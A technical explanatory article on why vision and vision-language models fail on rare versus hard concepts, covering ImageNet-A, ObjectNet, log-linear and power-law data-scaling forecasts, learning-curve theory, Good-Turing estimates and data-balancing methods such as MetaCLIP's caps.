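A picture is rare if the training data contains few like it, and hard if a particular model tends to get it wrong. A picture can be rare, hard, both or neither, as in the examples below. The second row comes from a CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Common | most photographs of dragonflies | about one dragonfly photograph in nine, for an older classifier |
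| Rare | potter's wheel (one matching caption, 72% accuracy) | curly-coated retriever (one matching caption, 6% accuracy) |

A model's average error combines the two:

R = Σ_z p(z) · r(z)

A kind of picture z is rare if its share of the data, p(z), is small, and hard if the model's error on it, r(z), is large. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one kind makes up 10% of the data and has a 20% error rate, while another makes up 0.1% and has an 80% error rate. The first adds 2 percentage points to the average error and the second adds 0.08, so most mistakes can involve common things even if the model is much worse at rare ones.

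### Rare and hard episodes on city streets

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, measured rarity and difficulty separately on the same data, for a navigation task rather than classification. They cut about 500 hours of street-walking videos from 30 cities into ten-second episodes. A model is given the first five seconds and a nearby goal, and plans the path for the remaining five.

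Each episode has a set of features that combine the detected objects, their rough positions and the walker's movement. If feature a occurs in DF(a) of N episodes, its weight is

IDF(a) = log [(N + 1) / (DF(a) + 1)]

which is large for uncommon features. An episode's rarity score is the sum of its weights divided by the square root of the number of features, and the top 5% count as rare. Difficulty is the distance between the planned path and the one the person took. An episode is hard if it is among the worst 3% by average distance or the worst 3% by distance at the end point. Together these two lists hold 4.92% of the episodes.

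Of the hard episodes, 24.18% were rare. Of the rare episodes, only 14.48% were hard. These figures don't quite fit the definitions, because if 5% of episodes were rare and 4.92% hard, the two percentages would be almost equal. They agree only if about 8.2% of episodes were rare (perhaps many tied at the cutoff). On that assumption, 1,000 episodes divide up like this:

| | Not hard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
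| Common | 881 | 37 |
| Rare | 70 | 12 |

Three-quarters of the hard episodes were common, although a rare episode was about three and a half times as likely to be hard as a common one.

Some of the overlap may come from clutter. With the square root in the formula, an episode with 16 features of weight 2 scores 8, the same as one with four features of weight 4. A busy street can therefore count as rare without containing anything unusual, and busy streets are probably harder to walk through. Some of the difficulty is also specific to navigation, since there may be several good ways to reach the goal but only the one the person chose counts as correct.

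Xia and colleagues then trained the model further on hard episodes. This reduced its average error on hard test episodes from 0.286 to 0.230 metres, while further training on random episodes reduced it only to 0.277. But training on hard episodes also raised the model's error over the whole test from 0.094 to 0.121 metres. They didn't try training it further on rare episodes, which would have helped to show how much of the difficulty comes from rarity.

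### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues selected because classifiers failed on them (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They chose 200 ImageNet classes and deliberately left out rare ones, such as the snow leopard. ImageNet also has roughly equal numbers of training pictures per class, so class frequency can explain very little of these failures.

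The researchers downloaded photographs from iNaturalist (a website for wildlife sightings), Flickr and DuckDuckGo, and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each type of confusion could appear and picked out clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network filtering and 80 were included in the final collection.

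Other networks failed on these photographs too. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, scored about 2%, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

Rare settings probably explain some of the failures. The networks associated snow with shovels and wood with nails, so they may have had difficulty recognizing a shovel without snow or a nail without wood. Other mistakes, such as labeling pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, are harder to explain this way.

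*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that a method based on object detection did much better than ordinary classifiers, and concludes that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds are an important cause of the classifiers' failures. Only the unusual backgrounds are necessarily rare. A dragonfly that takes up a fiftieth of the picture is hard to find even against a common background. Nobody seems to have counted how often these settings occur in training data, so the share of failures due to rare settings is unknown.

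The scores have changed a lot since 2019. The first row below comes from *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), and the others come from *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). PE-Core is the image-text model from *Perception Encoder* (2025).

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.4% | 44.5% |
| C-RADIOv4-SO400M | 81.1% | 80.9% |
| SigLIP 2 So400M | 83.8% | 85.6% |
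| PE-Core-L/14 | 83.6% | 90.2% |

PE-Core does about as well as people are estimated to do. It scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, but ImageNet-A has fewer, more distinct classes and hand-checked labels, so the higher score doesn't mean that the selected photographs are easier.

Newer models learn from web collections that show each class in many more settings than ImageNet does, which fits the idea that rare settings caused many of the old failures. But the networks and training methods also changed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ten times as much training data raised accuracy by less than 10%, and that better network designs looked more promising.

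Huang and colleagues changed only the training images. A network trained on 85 million unfiltered images scored 73.4% on ImageNet-A. Removing bad and redundant images left 64 million and raised the score to 74.6%. Sampling 40 million of those more evenly across groups of similar images, which should make unusual content more frequent, lowered the score to 73.5%. This is weak evidence that frequency does not predict failures on ImageNet-A, because the training set also shrank and the network was trained to imitate larger models that had been trained on other data.

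### ObjectNet

ObjectNet, a set of about 50,000 photos of household objects taken at odd angles, has 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

Rare settings could explain more of the failures here than on ImageNet-A, because the photographs are unusual by design and nobody selected them for fooling a classifier.

Training on more ordinary web pictures may not improve accuracy on ObjectNet. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* describes further training of the small CLIP model on CC-12M. With CLIP's usual training method, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.3% on ImageNet and from 44.2% to 47.2% on sketches, but fell from 54.7% to 51.6% on ObjectNet. CC-12M may contain few objects at odd angles, or the model may have forgotten some of what it learned from OpenAI's larger dataset.

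Those scores come from a small, old model. The larger SigLIP 2 model scored 86.2% on ObjectNet in 2025. So neither collection is much of a challenge for the best recent models, and the remaining failures on common classes need other explanations.

### Lookalikes, names, labels and small objects

Models confuse similar classes at any frequency, but frequency also matters more when classes are similar. Wen and colleagues correlated class frequency with CLIP's accuracy on several datasets beyond ImageNet. For models trained on at least 400 million image-text pairs, the correlation was weak on most of these datasets but stronger on those of bird species, flower species and satellite images. A few examples may be enough for a model to tell a potter's wheel from the other classes, but not to tell one sparrow species from another.

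More data can't fix errors caused by ambiguous names or wrong labels, because a model can recognize the object and still be marked wrong.

A picture can also show several classes when the test accepts only one. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues left out groups of classes that tend to overlap, such as "sink", "medicine cabinet" and "pill bottle", which could all be correct for a photograph of a bathroom. Graduate students memorised the classes before choosing photographs so that they could avoid such pictures.

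Frequency only partly predicts failures on small and partly hidden objects. ImageNet's pictures tend to be simple close-ups, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so distant or half-hidden objects are rare in them. Training on more pictures of distant objects should help, but not when the object covers so few pixels that its distinguishing details are gone.

### Rare concepts that are easy

Wen and colleagues list the CLIP model's accuracy on each of the 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten matching captions in YFCC-15M. We can group them by the number of captions:

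| Matching captions | Classes | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 9 | 42% | 10–98% |
| 3 or 4 | 7 | 77% | 50–100% |
| 0 to 2 | 13 | 36% | 0–82% |

The class with 100% accuracy had three matching captions. Counts this low are unreliable and a poor guide to which rare classes the model can recognise.

A class's visual similarity to other classes seems to predict failures better than its frequency does. Of the last five classes on Wen and colleagues' list, one is the potter's wheel, which hardly resembles anything else in ImageNet. The other four are dog breeds, which the model has to distinguish from more than a hundred others, and it scored between 6% and 48% on them.

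A concept's resemblance to a common one can make it easier or harder to recognize. A model trained on many images of retrievers has already learned most of what a curly-coated retriever looks like, and the name describes the dog well. That should make it easy to tell the dog from a sofa or a snake. But ImageNet also includes the golden retriever and the Labrador, and the model has to choose among them. If ImageNet had only one retriever class, the same training would probably be enough.

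### Predicting errors from a model's geometry

A model's representations may predict individual failures better than frequency does. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on language models. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space of many dimensions. If two concepts have similar directions, they may interfere when a task needs both, and the model may fail to combine them even though it can handle each one separately.

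Their measure, compositional interference, uses the cosines of the angles between the directions. For a set S of concepts with directions a_i, it is

CI = max_i (1/|S|) · Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

Suppose the cosines for the command "jump left twice" are 0.1 for "jump" and "left", 0.5 for "jump" and "twice", and 0.2 for "left" and "twice". The sums are 0.6 for "jump", 0.3 for "left" and 0.7 for "twice", so CI = 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23. This calculation doesn't require running the model on the full command.

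Lu and colleagues compared CI with frequency and co-occurrence on SCAN, a text-only task in which a model translates short artificial commands into sequences of actions. They trained small models on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands and tested them on new ones. In 11 of the 13 settings, CI correlated more strongly with correct answers than either frequency or co-occurrence did.

All the correlations were weak, however. The strongest were 0.28 for CI, 0.14 for co-occurrence and 0.13 for frequency, ignoring the signs. SCAN is also a poor test of whether frequency matters. Its commands use only about a dozen different words, and every training set had 100,000 examples, so probably no word was as rare as "night snake" is on the web.

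The geometry partly reflects the training data anyway. Lu and colleagues trained 75 models on identical data with different random starting points and tested how well each model's CI ranking predicted the failures of all 75 models. On average, a model's own ranking came 42nd of 75 at predicting its failures, counting from the worst, where 38th would mean it was no better than the others. The difference is statistically significant but small, which suggests that most of what CI predicts is common to all the models.

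Lu and colleagues also found that CI predicted errors in larger language models on two-step questions and on factual questions in other languages. They didn't compare CI with frequency in these tests, because the training data of such models is usually unavailable or too large to count.

Nobody seems to have tried CI on image recognition. The closest parallel is Wen and colleagues' finding that large CLIP models fail mainly on classes whose nearest neighbours are very close in the model's feature space. That closeness is between two possible answers for one object, whereas CI concerns two concepts that a model has to use together.

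### How much of the variation does frequency explain?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relation accounts for. For rank correlations, this is variation in the ranks. The table uses results for single classes, commands or episodes rather than averages over many classes, because averaging removes most of the variation in question.

| Model and test | What varies | Correlation with frequency | Share explained |
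|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet | accuracy per class, by rank | 0.76 | 58% |
| LLaVA-1.5 on flowers | accuracy per class, by rank | 0.40 | 16% |
| LLaVA's image network alone on ImageNet, with LLaVA's counts | accuracy per class, by rank | −0.13 | 2% |
| small language models on SCAN | success on single commands | up to 0.13 in size | under 2% |
| urban navigation | whether an episode is hard | about 0.1 to 0.2 | 1–4% |

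The navigation range is derived from the reported overlaps, and it is as wide as it is because the number of rare episodes is uncertain. The shares are lower for single commands and episodes than for classes because a class's accuracy is already an average over many pictures.

LLaVA's 58% is the exception, but it overstates how much frequency affects what the model can see because it includes the model's tendency to answer with common, general names. For Beery and colleagues' camera-trap network, lines fitted to error against the number of training examples explained an average of 26% of the variation in error.

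Wen and colleagues describe the correlation between frequency and accuracy across ImageNet classes as weak for CLIP models, using counts from the models' own training data. They use rank correlations because ordinary correlations can miss a relation when counts are extremely unequal, even on a logarithmic scale. A rank correlation of 0.3, for example, would mean that frequency accounts for 9% of the variation between classes.

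## How much data would reliable recognition of rare concepts need?

The log-linear relation between frequency and accuracy can serve as a forecast. Suppose a concept with f examples has accuracy a + b · log₁₀ f. With m times as many examples, its accuracy becomes

a + b · log₁₀(m · f) = a + b · log₁₀ f + b · log₁₀ m

The gain is Δ = b · log₁₀ m, so a gain of Δ points needs

m = 10^(Δ/b)

times as many examples. With b = 10, a gain of 10 points takes ten times as many examples, and a gain of 30 points takes a thousand times as many. Udandarao and colleagues therefore describe the need for data as exponential. Since b is in the exponent, small differences in the slope matter a great deal. At b = 6, the same 30 points would take 100,000 times as many examples.

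### A forecast for ImageNet's rare classes

Parashar and colleagues tested CLIP models on the rarest 20% of ImageNet's classes. Average accuracy was 55.2% for the model trained on LAION-400M and 61.0% for the one trained on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. If each class also became five times as frequent, then

b = (61.0 − 55.2) / log₁₀ 5 ≈ 8.3

At 8.3 points per tenfold increase in data, the 29-point gain from 61% to 90% would take 10^(29/8.3), or about 3,100, times as much data as LAION-2B. That is about 6 trillion image-text pairs. The 90% would be an average, so results for individual classes could still be much worse.

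The same formula gives 99% accuracy at 38,000 times the data, 100% at 50,000 times, and more than 100% beyond that. The formula must therefore fail somewhere near 100% accuracy, and even a forecast for 90% depends on where it starts to fail.

### The same two points, other curves

Bird classifiers followed a different pattern, in which each tenfold increase in pictures divided the error by a roughly constant factor. That suggests fitting a power law in the error, error = k · f^(−β), to the same two results. The error fell from 44.8% to 39.0%, so

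β = log(44.8/39.0) / log 5 ≈ 0.086

and cutting the error to 10% would take (39.0/10)^(1/β), or about 7 million times as much data.

Two other curves pass through both points. One is S-shaped, with the logarithm of the odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones) rising in a straight line. The other is a power law in which the error levels off at 5%. The table shows how much data each curve would require, as a multiple of the size of LAION-2B.

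| Target accuracy | Log-linear | S-shaped | Power law | Power law with a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| 80% | 190 | 560 | 2,300 | 4,300 |
| 90% | 3,100 | 130,000 | 7 million | 320 million |

The forecasts for 70% agree within a factor of two, but those for 90% differ by a factor of 100,000. The 90% forecast depends heavily on which curve is right, and two data points aren't enough to determine that. Even a third model, trained on ten times as much data as LAION-2B, might not settle it, because the log-linear formula predicts a gain of 8.3 points and the power law predicts 7.0, which is a small difference for a single training run.

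Small errors in the two measurements would also change the forecast substantially. If the true gain from LAION-400M to LAION-2B were 4.8 points instead of 5.8, the log-linear forecast for 90% would be about 17,000 times the data, and if it were 6.8 points, about 960 times. The two models also differed in training, including how many pictures each processed in total, so some of the 5.8 points may not come from the larger dataset.

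The common classes give a reason to expect the worse forecasts. They started at 64.8% and gained only 3.2 points from the same fivefold increase, a slope of 4.6 points per tenfold increase. If the rare classes slow down to that rate once they reach 64.8%, they will need about 900,000 times as much data to reach 90%, not 3,100. (The slopes may differ for other reasons, such as more lookalikes among the common classes.)

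Wrong labels might also prevent models from reaching 90% accuracy. With about 12% of ImageNet's labels wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 88%.

*How much data do you need?*, a 2024 paper on predicting the training set size each class requires, describes an S-shaped estimator that includes the pure power law as a special case and performs better than it. But a more flexible curve has more constants to fit, so it needs more than two measurements.

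Recognition may not always need this much data. If error fell with added pictures at the same rate as it did for Van Horn and Perona's bird classifiers, reducing it from 39% to 10% would take at most about 90 times as many pictures. However, their pictures had reliable labels, and the network had to learn only birds.

### An early logarithmic law

The idea that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data is older than CLIP. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images with automatically assigned labels, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They trained networks on between 10 million and 300 million of the images, then trained the networks further for tasks such as finding objects in photographs. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images and hadn't levelled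 off at 300 million.

The gains from more data could be small. A network trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures scored 77.5% on ImageNet, while one trained first on JFT-300M scored 79.2%. That is 1.7 points for about 250 times as many images, or 0.7 points per tenfold increase. Larger networks benefited more. On one object detection test, the extra data added about 3 points for a 152-layer network and 1.9 points for a 50-layer one. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), later work on Instagram pictures also found logarithmic growth and seemed similarly limited by network size.

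These results measure average performance, which is a poor guide to performance on rare concepts because JFT-300M's images are spread unevenly across categories. It has more than 2 million pictures of flowers, but over 3,000 of its 18,291 categories have fewer than 100 pictures each, and about 2,000 have fewer than 20. Enlarging the whole collection until a category with 20 pictures had 1,000 would require a total of 15 billion images.

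### Why error might follow a power law

The long tail itself may explain why progress is so slow. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed about the simplest learner possible. It memorises the label of every item it sees and makes a mistake only when it meets an item for the first time. If item i makes up a share θ_i of the data, the expected error after n examples is

E_n = Σ_i θ_i · (1 − θ_i)^n

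This is the chance that the next item is i, multiplied by the chance that i hasn't appeared before, added up over all items.

Suppose the items follow a power law, with θ_i proportional to i^−(α+1). After n examples, the learner has probably seen most items that make up more than 1/n of the data and few of the rarer ones. The boundary lies at a rank of about n^(1/(α+1)). The items beyond it make up a share of the data proportional to that rank raised to the power −α, so

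E_n ∝ n^(−β), with β = α/(α+1)

With α = 1, β is 1/2, and halving the error takes four times as much data. With α = 0.1, β is 1/11, and halving the error takes 2¹¹ (2,048) times as much. The second case has a much heavier tail, so each new batch of data still leaves many items unseen.

The shape of this curve depends on how the items are distributed. With only 1,000 equally common items, the error after n examples would fall roughly as e^(−n/1000), reaching about 0.7% at 5,000 examples.

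The power law fitted to ImageNet's rare classes had β ≈ 0.086. In Hutter's model, this corresponds to α ≈ 0.094, so frequency would fall with rank to the power −1.09, close to the −1 of Zipf's law. The match may be a coincidence. Hutter's model weights each item's error by its frequency, while the ImageNet average counts every class equally. LAION also presumably contains at least some pictures of nearly every ImageNet class, so the unseen "items" would have to be something smaller, such as subtypes or unusual views. Hutter also shows that random variation grows relative to the error as n increases, so a smooth curve requires averaging many runs, which is another reason not to rely on two CLIP models.

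### Learning in steps

One example is rarely enough to learn a concept. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network has to learn many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that it learns each one only when the training data contains at least τ examples that use it. If the quanta's frequencies follow the same power law as before, the rarest one learned from D examples has a frequency of about τ/D. The part of the error that training can remove then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), the same exponent as for the memorising learner. A larger τ increases the data needed for a given error but doesn't change the exponent.

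They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask used a different set of three bits from a string of 100, and the network had to work out whether the number of ones among the three was odd or even. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Accuracy on each improved abruptly once there was enough data, but the average loss fell smoothly, in line with the predicted exponent of 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29.

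The smooth curves for CLIP could be averages of similar steps. If concepts need different numbers of examples, and these thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in data takes the same number of concepts past their thresholds. Average accuracy then rises log-linearly, even though no single concept's accuracy does. If most thresholds cluster around a typical value, the average is S-shaped instead. Steps at different thresholds would fit the wide range of accuracies among CLIP's rare classes, but so would differences in how many lookalikes those classes have.

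Michaud and colleagues found less tidy results in real language models than in the artificial task. As model size increased, predictions of some words improved suddenly, but most improved gradually. They suggest that most predictions depend on several quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law from more basic assumptions but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

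Zipf-like distributions also occur outside language and photographs. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of board positions in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law. But a picture combines many features, and a learner that only memorises whole items can't use the features they share. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) therefore combines Zipf-distributed features with data in which small features make up larger ones. These theories explain why power laws are plausible, but they don't yet give the exponent for recognising a particular rare concept, such as the night snake.

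### Concepts that have never appeared

The formula m = 10^(Δ/b) can't help with a concept that has no examples, because any multiple of zero is zero. But it is possible to estimate how often such concepts will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

P(the next example shows a new concept) ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of examples so far and N₁ is the number of concepts that have occurred exactly once.

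Suppose 100 animal photographs show 50 dogs, 30 cats, 15 horses and five other kinds of animal once each. The estimated chance that the next photograph shows a new kind of animal is 5/100, or 5%, because if we set aside each photograph in turn and compared it with the other 99, five of the 100 would show a kind of animal not found among the rest.

This is the same quantity as the error in Hutter's model, apart from a difference of one example. The expected value of N₁/n is Σ θ_i · (1 − θ_i)^(n−1), which is E_(n−1). (He points out that statisticians had already used an equivalent model to estimate the chance of discovering a new species.)

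If a larger collection of a million labelled objects includes 20,000 concepts that occur only once, the chance that the next object belongs to a new concept is about 2%. If concept frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.1, halving that chance to 1% would take about 2 billion objects. With α = 1, it would take 4 million.

The estimate can also cover concepts that have appeared but are still too rare to learn. If a model needs τ examples of each concept, the chance that the next object belongs to a concept with fewer than τ examples so far is roughly the share of existing examples whose concept has occurred at most τ times. For instance, if τ = 100 and such concepts account for 150,000 of the million objects, that chance is about 15%.

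The estimate is less reliable for web data because it assumes that examples are independent, and many web pictures have copies. If a concept's only picture is duplicated, the concept counts as seen twice, which lowers the estimate. Tagging errors, which are especially common for rare concepts, can raise or lower it. The list of concepts also has to be open, because software that checks pictures only against a list of 4,029 names will never count a concept outside it.

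The estimate also can't show which concepts are missing or how many there are. A 2% chance of a new concept could mean 100 unseen concepts that each make up 0.02% of the data, or two million that each make up 0.000001%.

### One hundred billion examples

The largest direct test of adding more web data comes from Google DeepMind. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* describes WebLI-100B, a collection of 100 billion image-text pairs, and random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. The researchers trained SigLIP models on all three datasets. SigLIP learns to match images with text, much as CLIP does.

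The main comparison measures the benefit of variety while holding the amount of training constant at 100 billion pairs per model. Models trained on the smallest collection went through it 100 times, compared with ten times for the middle collection and once for the largest. A concept found in one of every 10 million pairs therefore came up about 10,000 times in each run, but the number of different examples was 100, 1,000 or 10,000, depending on the collection.

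These are the largest model's scores. The language tests measure how often it correctly matches pictures and captions.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| COCO, caption for a picture | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Dollar Street, guessing the place | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
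| 28 common web languages, average | 46.6% | 56.9% | 58.2% |
| 7 rare web languages, average | 13.4% | 26.3% | 29.1% |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference (p = 0.9) on what the researchers call Western-centric benchmarks, which include ImageNet, COCO and a collection of pet breeds. For the largest model, the average score on these tests rose by less than 0.1 points. Scores on the cultural-diversity tests improved significantly (p = 0.002), by 2.3 points on average.

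Most of that cultural gain came from three tests in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, after seeing ten examples from each place. The largest model gained 2.7 to 5.4 points on these tests, but only 0.1 to 1.3 points on the three in which it names an object or a landmark. Recognising that a kitchen is probably in Nepal may require some knowledge of rare settings, but it isn't the same as recognising an object in the kitchen, such as soap. The results are therefore weaker evidence about recognising rare concepts than the cultural average suggests.

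On ImageNet, the first tenfold increase in data added 4.0 points of accuracy and the second added 0.7. The log-linear formula would predict another 4.0 for the second increase, and a pure power law about 3.5. The researchers instead fit a power law with a floor, f(x) = α · x^(−c) + ε, to the error as training on each collection continues. The floor ε corresponds to an accuracy of 73.3%, 75.5% and 76.7% for the three collections, so even with unlimited training, the second tenfold increase would add less than the first. However, most ImageNet classes are fairly common on the web, and the average could hide larger gains on the rare ones.

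In the language results, which reach further down the tail, Telugu pages supplied 0.036% of the data, so the three collections contained roughly 360,000, 3.6 million and 36 million Telugu pairs. The largest model found the right picture for a Telugu caption 1.8%, 15.6% and 20.4% of the time. Maori made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million pairs in the largest collection, and the success rate never rose above 0.5%. These results fit the S-shaped curve and the quanta, which would both predict almost no progress, then a jump, then slower gains. However, a language covers many concepts, and two languages are too few to establish a threshold.

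More data also didn't consistently improve multimodal language models. When the researchers used a mid-sized version as the frozen image network of PaliGemma, one such model, PaliGemma's average score was 75.1 with 1 billion pairs, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion.

### What quality filtering removed

Developers usually filter web data before training, which makes rare concepts less certain to remain in the data. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a CLIP model to select 5 billion well-matched English image-text pairs, then compared them with 5 billion random English pairs.

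With a mid-sized model and 30 billion pairs processed from each set, filtering raised the average score on Western-centric tests from 76.8% to 77.9% but lowered it on cultural-diversity tests from 50.5% to 45.0%. Accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street photograph was taken fell from 27.5% to 17.2%. The filter seems to have removed much of the material that helps distinguish places, although the researchers infer this from the scores and don't list what was removed. A CLIP model may give an accurate caption a low match score if it can't recognize the object or custom in the picture.

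The CLIP-filtered DataComp collection gave better results on "Let It Wag!" than LAION-2B did, so filtering doesn't always hurt recognition of rare concepts. The concepts in that test have English names, and many are well-documented species, while the cultural tests depend on things that English captions often leave out. Whether a filter helps probably depends on whether the model used for filtering recognises the concept.

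### Enlarging everything or collecting one concept

The largest forecasts assume that the whole dataset grows and that the number of examples of the rare concept grows with it. Collecting pictures of the concept alone is a different task. A concept that appears once in 10 million images has about 200 examples in a collection of 2 billion.

| Increase in examples | Examples needed | Size of the whole dataset, if everything grows | New images, if only the concept grows |
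|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2,000 | 20 billion | 1,800 |
| 100 times | 20,000 | 200 billion | 19,800 |
| 3,100 times | 620,000 | 6.2 trillion | about 620,000 |
| 7 million times | 1.4 billion | 14 quadrillion | about 1.4 billion |

In every row, enlarging the whole dataset takes 10 million times as many new images as adding only images of the rare concept, because only one new image in 10 million shows that concept. Even for 10,000 equally rare concepts, a tenfold increase would take 18 million targeted images, compared with 18 billion if the whole dataset were enlarged.

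Searching takes some extra time and storage, but not much. Parashar and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for ImageNet's thousand classes and retrieved 500 pictures of each. This took six hours, and the pictures filled 25 gigabytes, compared with about 10 terabytes for the full dataset. For the concept in the table, however, LAION-400M would contain only about 40 examples, and a caption search might not find them all.

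The two strategies may also affect accuracy differently. The slope of 8.3 comes from enlarging the whole dataset, so part of the gain may be due to features the model learned from pictures of other concepts. Among concepts within LAION-400M, accuracy rose by only about 6 points per tenfold increase in frequency. At that slope, a gain of 29 points would take 68,000 times as many examples of the concept. The bird experiments were more encouraging, since adding pictures of only ten species greatly improved accuracy on those species.

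Some concepts are too rare for the web to supply enough examples. If one image in 10 million shows a concept, the 100 billion image-text pairs in WebLI-100B contain about 10,000 examples of it. That is enough for the first row of the table but not the second, even if a search found every example. Anyone who needed 20,000 examples would have to find another source or take the photographs themselves.

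## What improves recognition of rare concepts without more data on everything?

Developers can increase a rare concept's share of the training data by dropping some pictures of common concepts, repeating pictures of the rare one, or searching for more pictures of that concept alone. If the model is already trained, they can use a different name for the concept in the prompt or train a small classifier on top of the model.

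### Capping the common concepts

MetaCLIP, from Meta, is a public version of the procedure that OpenAI used to choose CLIP's training data. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe the original algorithm:

1. Compile about 500,000 entries from WordNet and from the words, word pairs and page titles of English Wikipedia.
2. Search every caption in the raw web collection for these entries, and count the captions that match each one. Call this count n_e for entry e.
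3. Give each entry a probability p_e = min(1, t/n_e), where t is the cap. OpenAI used t = 20,000.
4. For each picture, make one random draw for every entry that its caption matches, and keep the picture if any draw succeeds.

A picture therefore survives with probability

1 − Π_e (1 − p_e)

where the product runs over the entries in its caption. Suppose (with invented counts) that 2 million captions mention a dog, 1 million mention a beach and 300 mention an ocarina. Then p is 1% for "dog", 2% for "beach" and 100% for "ocarina". A picture of a dog on a beach has a 3% chance of staying in the data, while a picture of a dog with an ocarina always stays. The cap is also softer than it sounds, because dogs get in through the other words in their captions. If every dog caption also mentioned something with a probability of 2%, about 60,000 dog pictures would remain instead of 20,000.

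The capped data is still long-tailed because a cap can't add pictures of rare concepts. Parashar and colleagues found an average of about 1,200 matches per entry in MetaCLIP's data, only 6% of the 20,000 allowed. Overlapping entries add to the imbalance because the same kind of shoe, for example, can fill the separate quotas for "sneaker" and "running shoes."

Liang and colleagues compare several models that use the same ViT-B/16 network. "Let It Wag!" is the test of 290 rare concepts.

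| Training data | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data, capped | 68.3% | 37.9% |
| MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs, capped | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| LAION-400M | 67.1% | 39.1% |
| LAION-400M, captions rewritten by a language model | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| LAION-400M, balanced by cluster | 67.5% | 45.5% |

MetaCLIP's data gives 7.4 points more than LAION-400M on rare concepts. I doubt the cap explains the whole gain, since OpenAI's data followed the same recipe and did slightly worse than LAION-400M. The two capped datasets came from different raw collections, and OpenAI has never published enough detail to show what else differed.

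### Extending the cap to other languages

A later version of MetaCLIP, with 2.5 billion English pairs, raised the cap to 170,000, which kept the share of matches from entries below the cap at 6%, as in OpenAI's data. Chuang and colleagues then extended the method to more than 300 languages. A cap of 170,000 would trim almost nothing in a language with few captions, so they set a separate cap for each language that kept this share at 6%.

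In a test with a small network, separate caps raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%, still below the 67.5% of a model trained only on English. Accuracy on ImageNet's classes translated into other languages stayed at 31.5%. The separate caps therefore mainly recovered some of the English accuracy lost to foreign-language pictures of common things. These results are not evidence that the caps improve recognition of rare concepts in other languages.

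The worldwide data itself did help with some concepts that are rare in English captions. The project's web page, *Meta CLIP 2*, mentions the Taipei 101 skyscraper as something that ordinary web data shows too seldom. On a test of landmarks, a large network scored 52.8% after training on English pairs, 65.8% after processing the same number of worldwide pairs, and 69.0% after processing 2.3 times as many. Its accuracy on household objects from around the world barely changed (37.2%, 37.2% and 37.9% on this version of Dollar Street).

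Accuracy on common classes fell unless the network was big enough. With 2.3 times as many pairs, ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8% for a ViT-L/14 network but rose from 80.4% to 81.3% for the larger ViT-H/14. The larger network also lost about a point when it processed only as many pairs as the English model, presumably because other languages had displaced more than half of the English pairs.

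### Balancing every batch

A cap fixes the dataset before training starts. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* describes a method that instead chooses pictures during training, using the concept labels in DataConcept. At each step, the algorithm draws 20,480 random pairs and selects 4,096 of them for training, one at a time. It always takes the picture with the highest score, which is the average of the following quantity over the concepts in the picture:

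(T_c − n_c)/T_c + 1/F_c

Here T_c is the target number of pictures for concept c, n_c is the number selected so far, and F_c is the number among the 20,480 candidates. A concept that has reached its target contributes zero.

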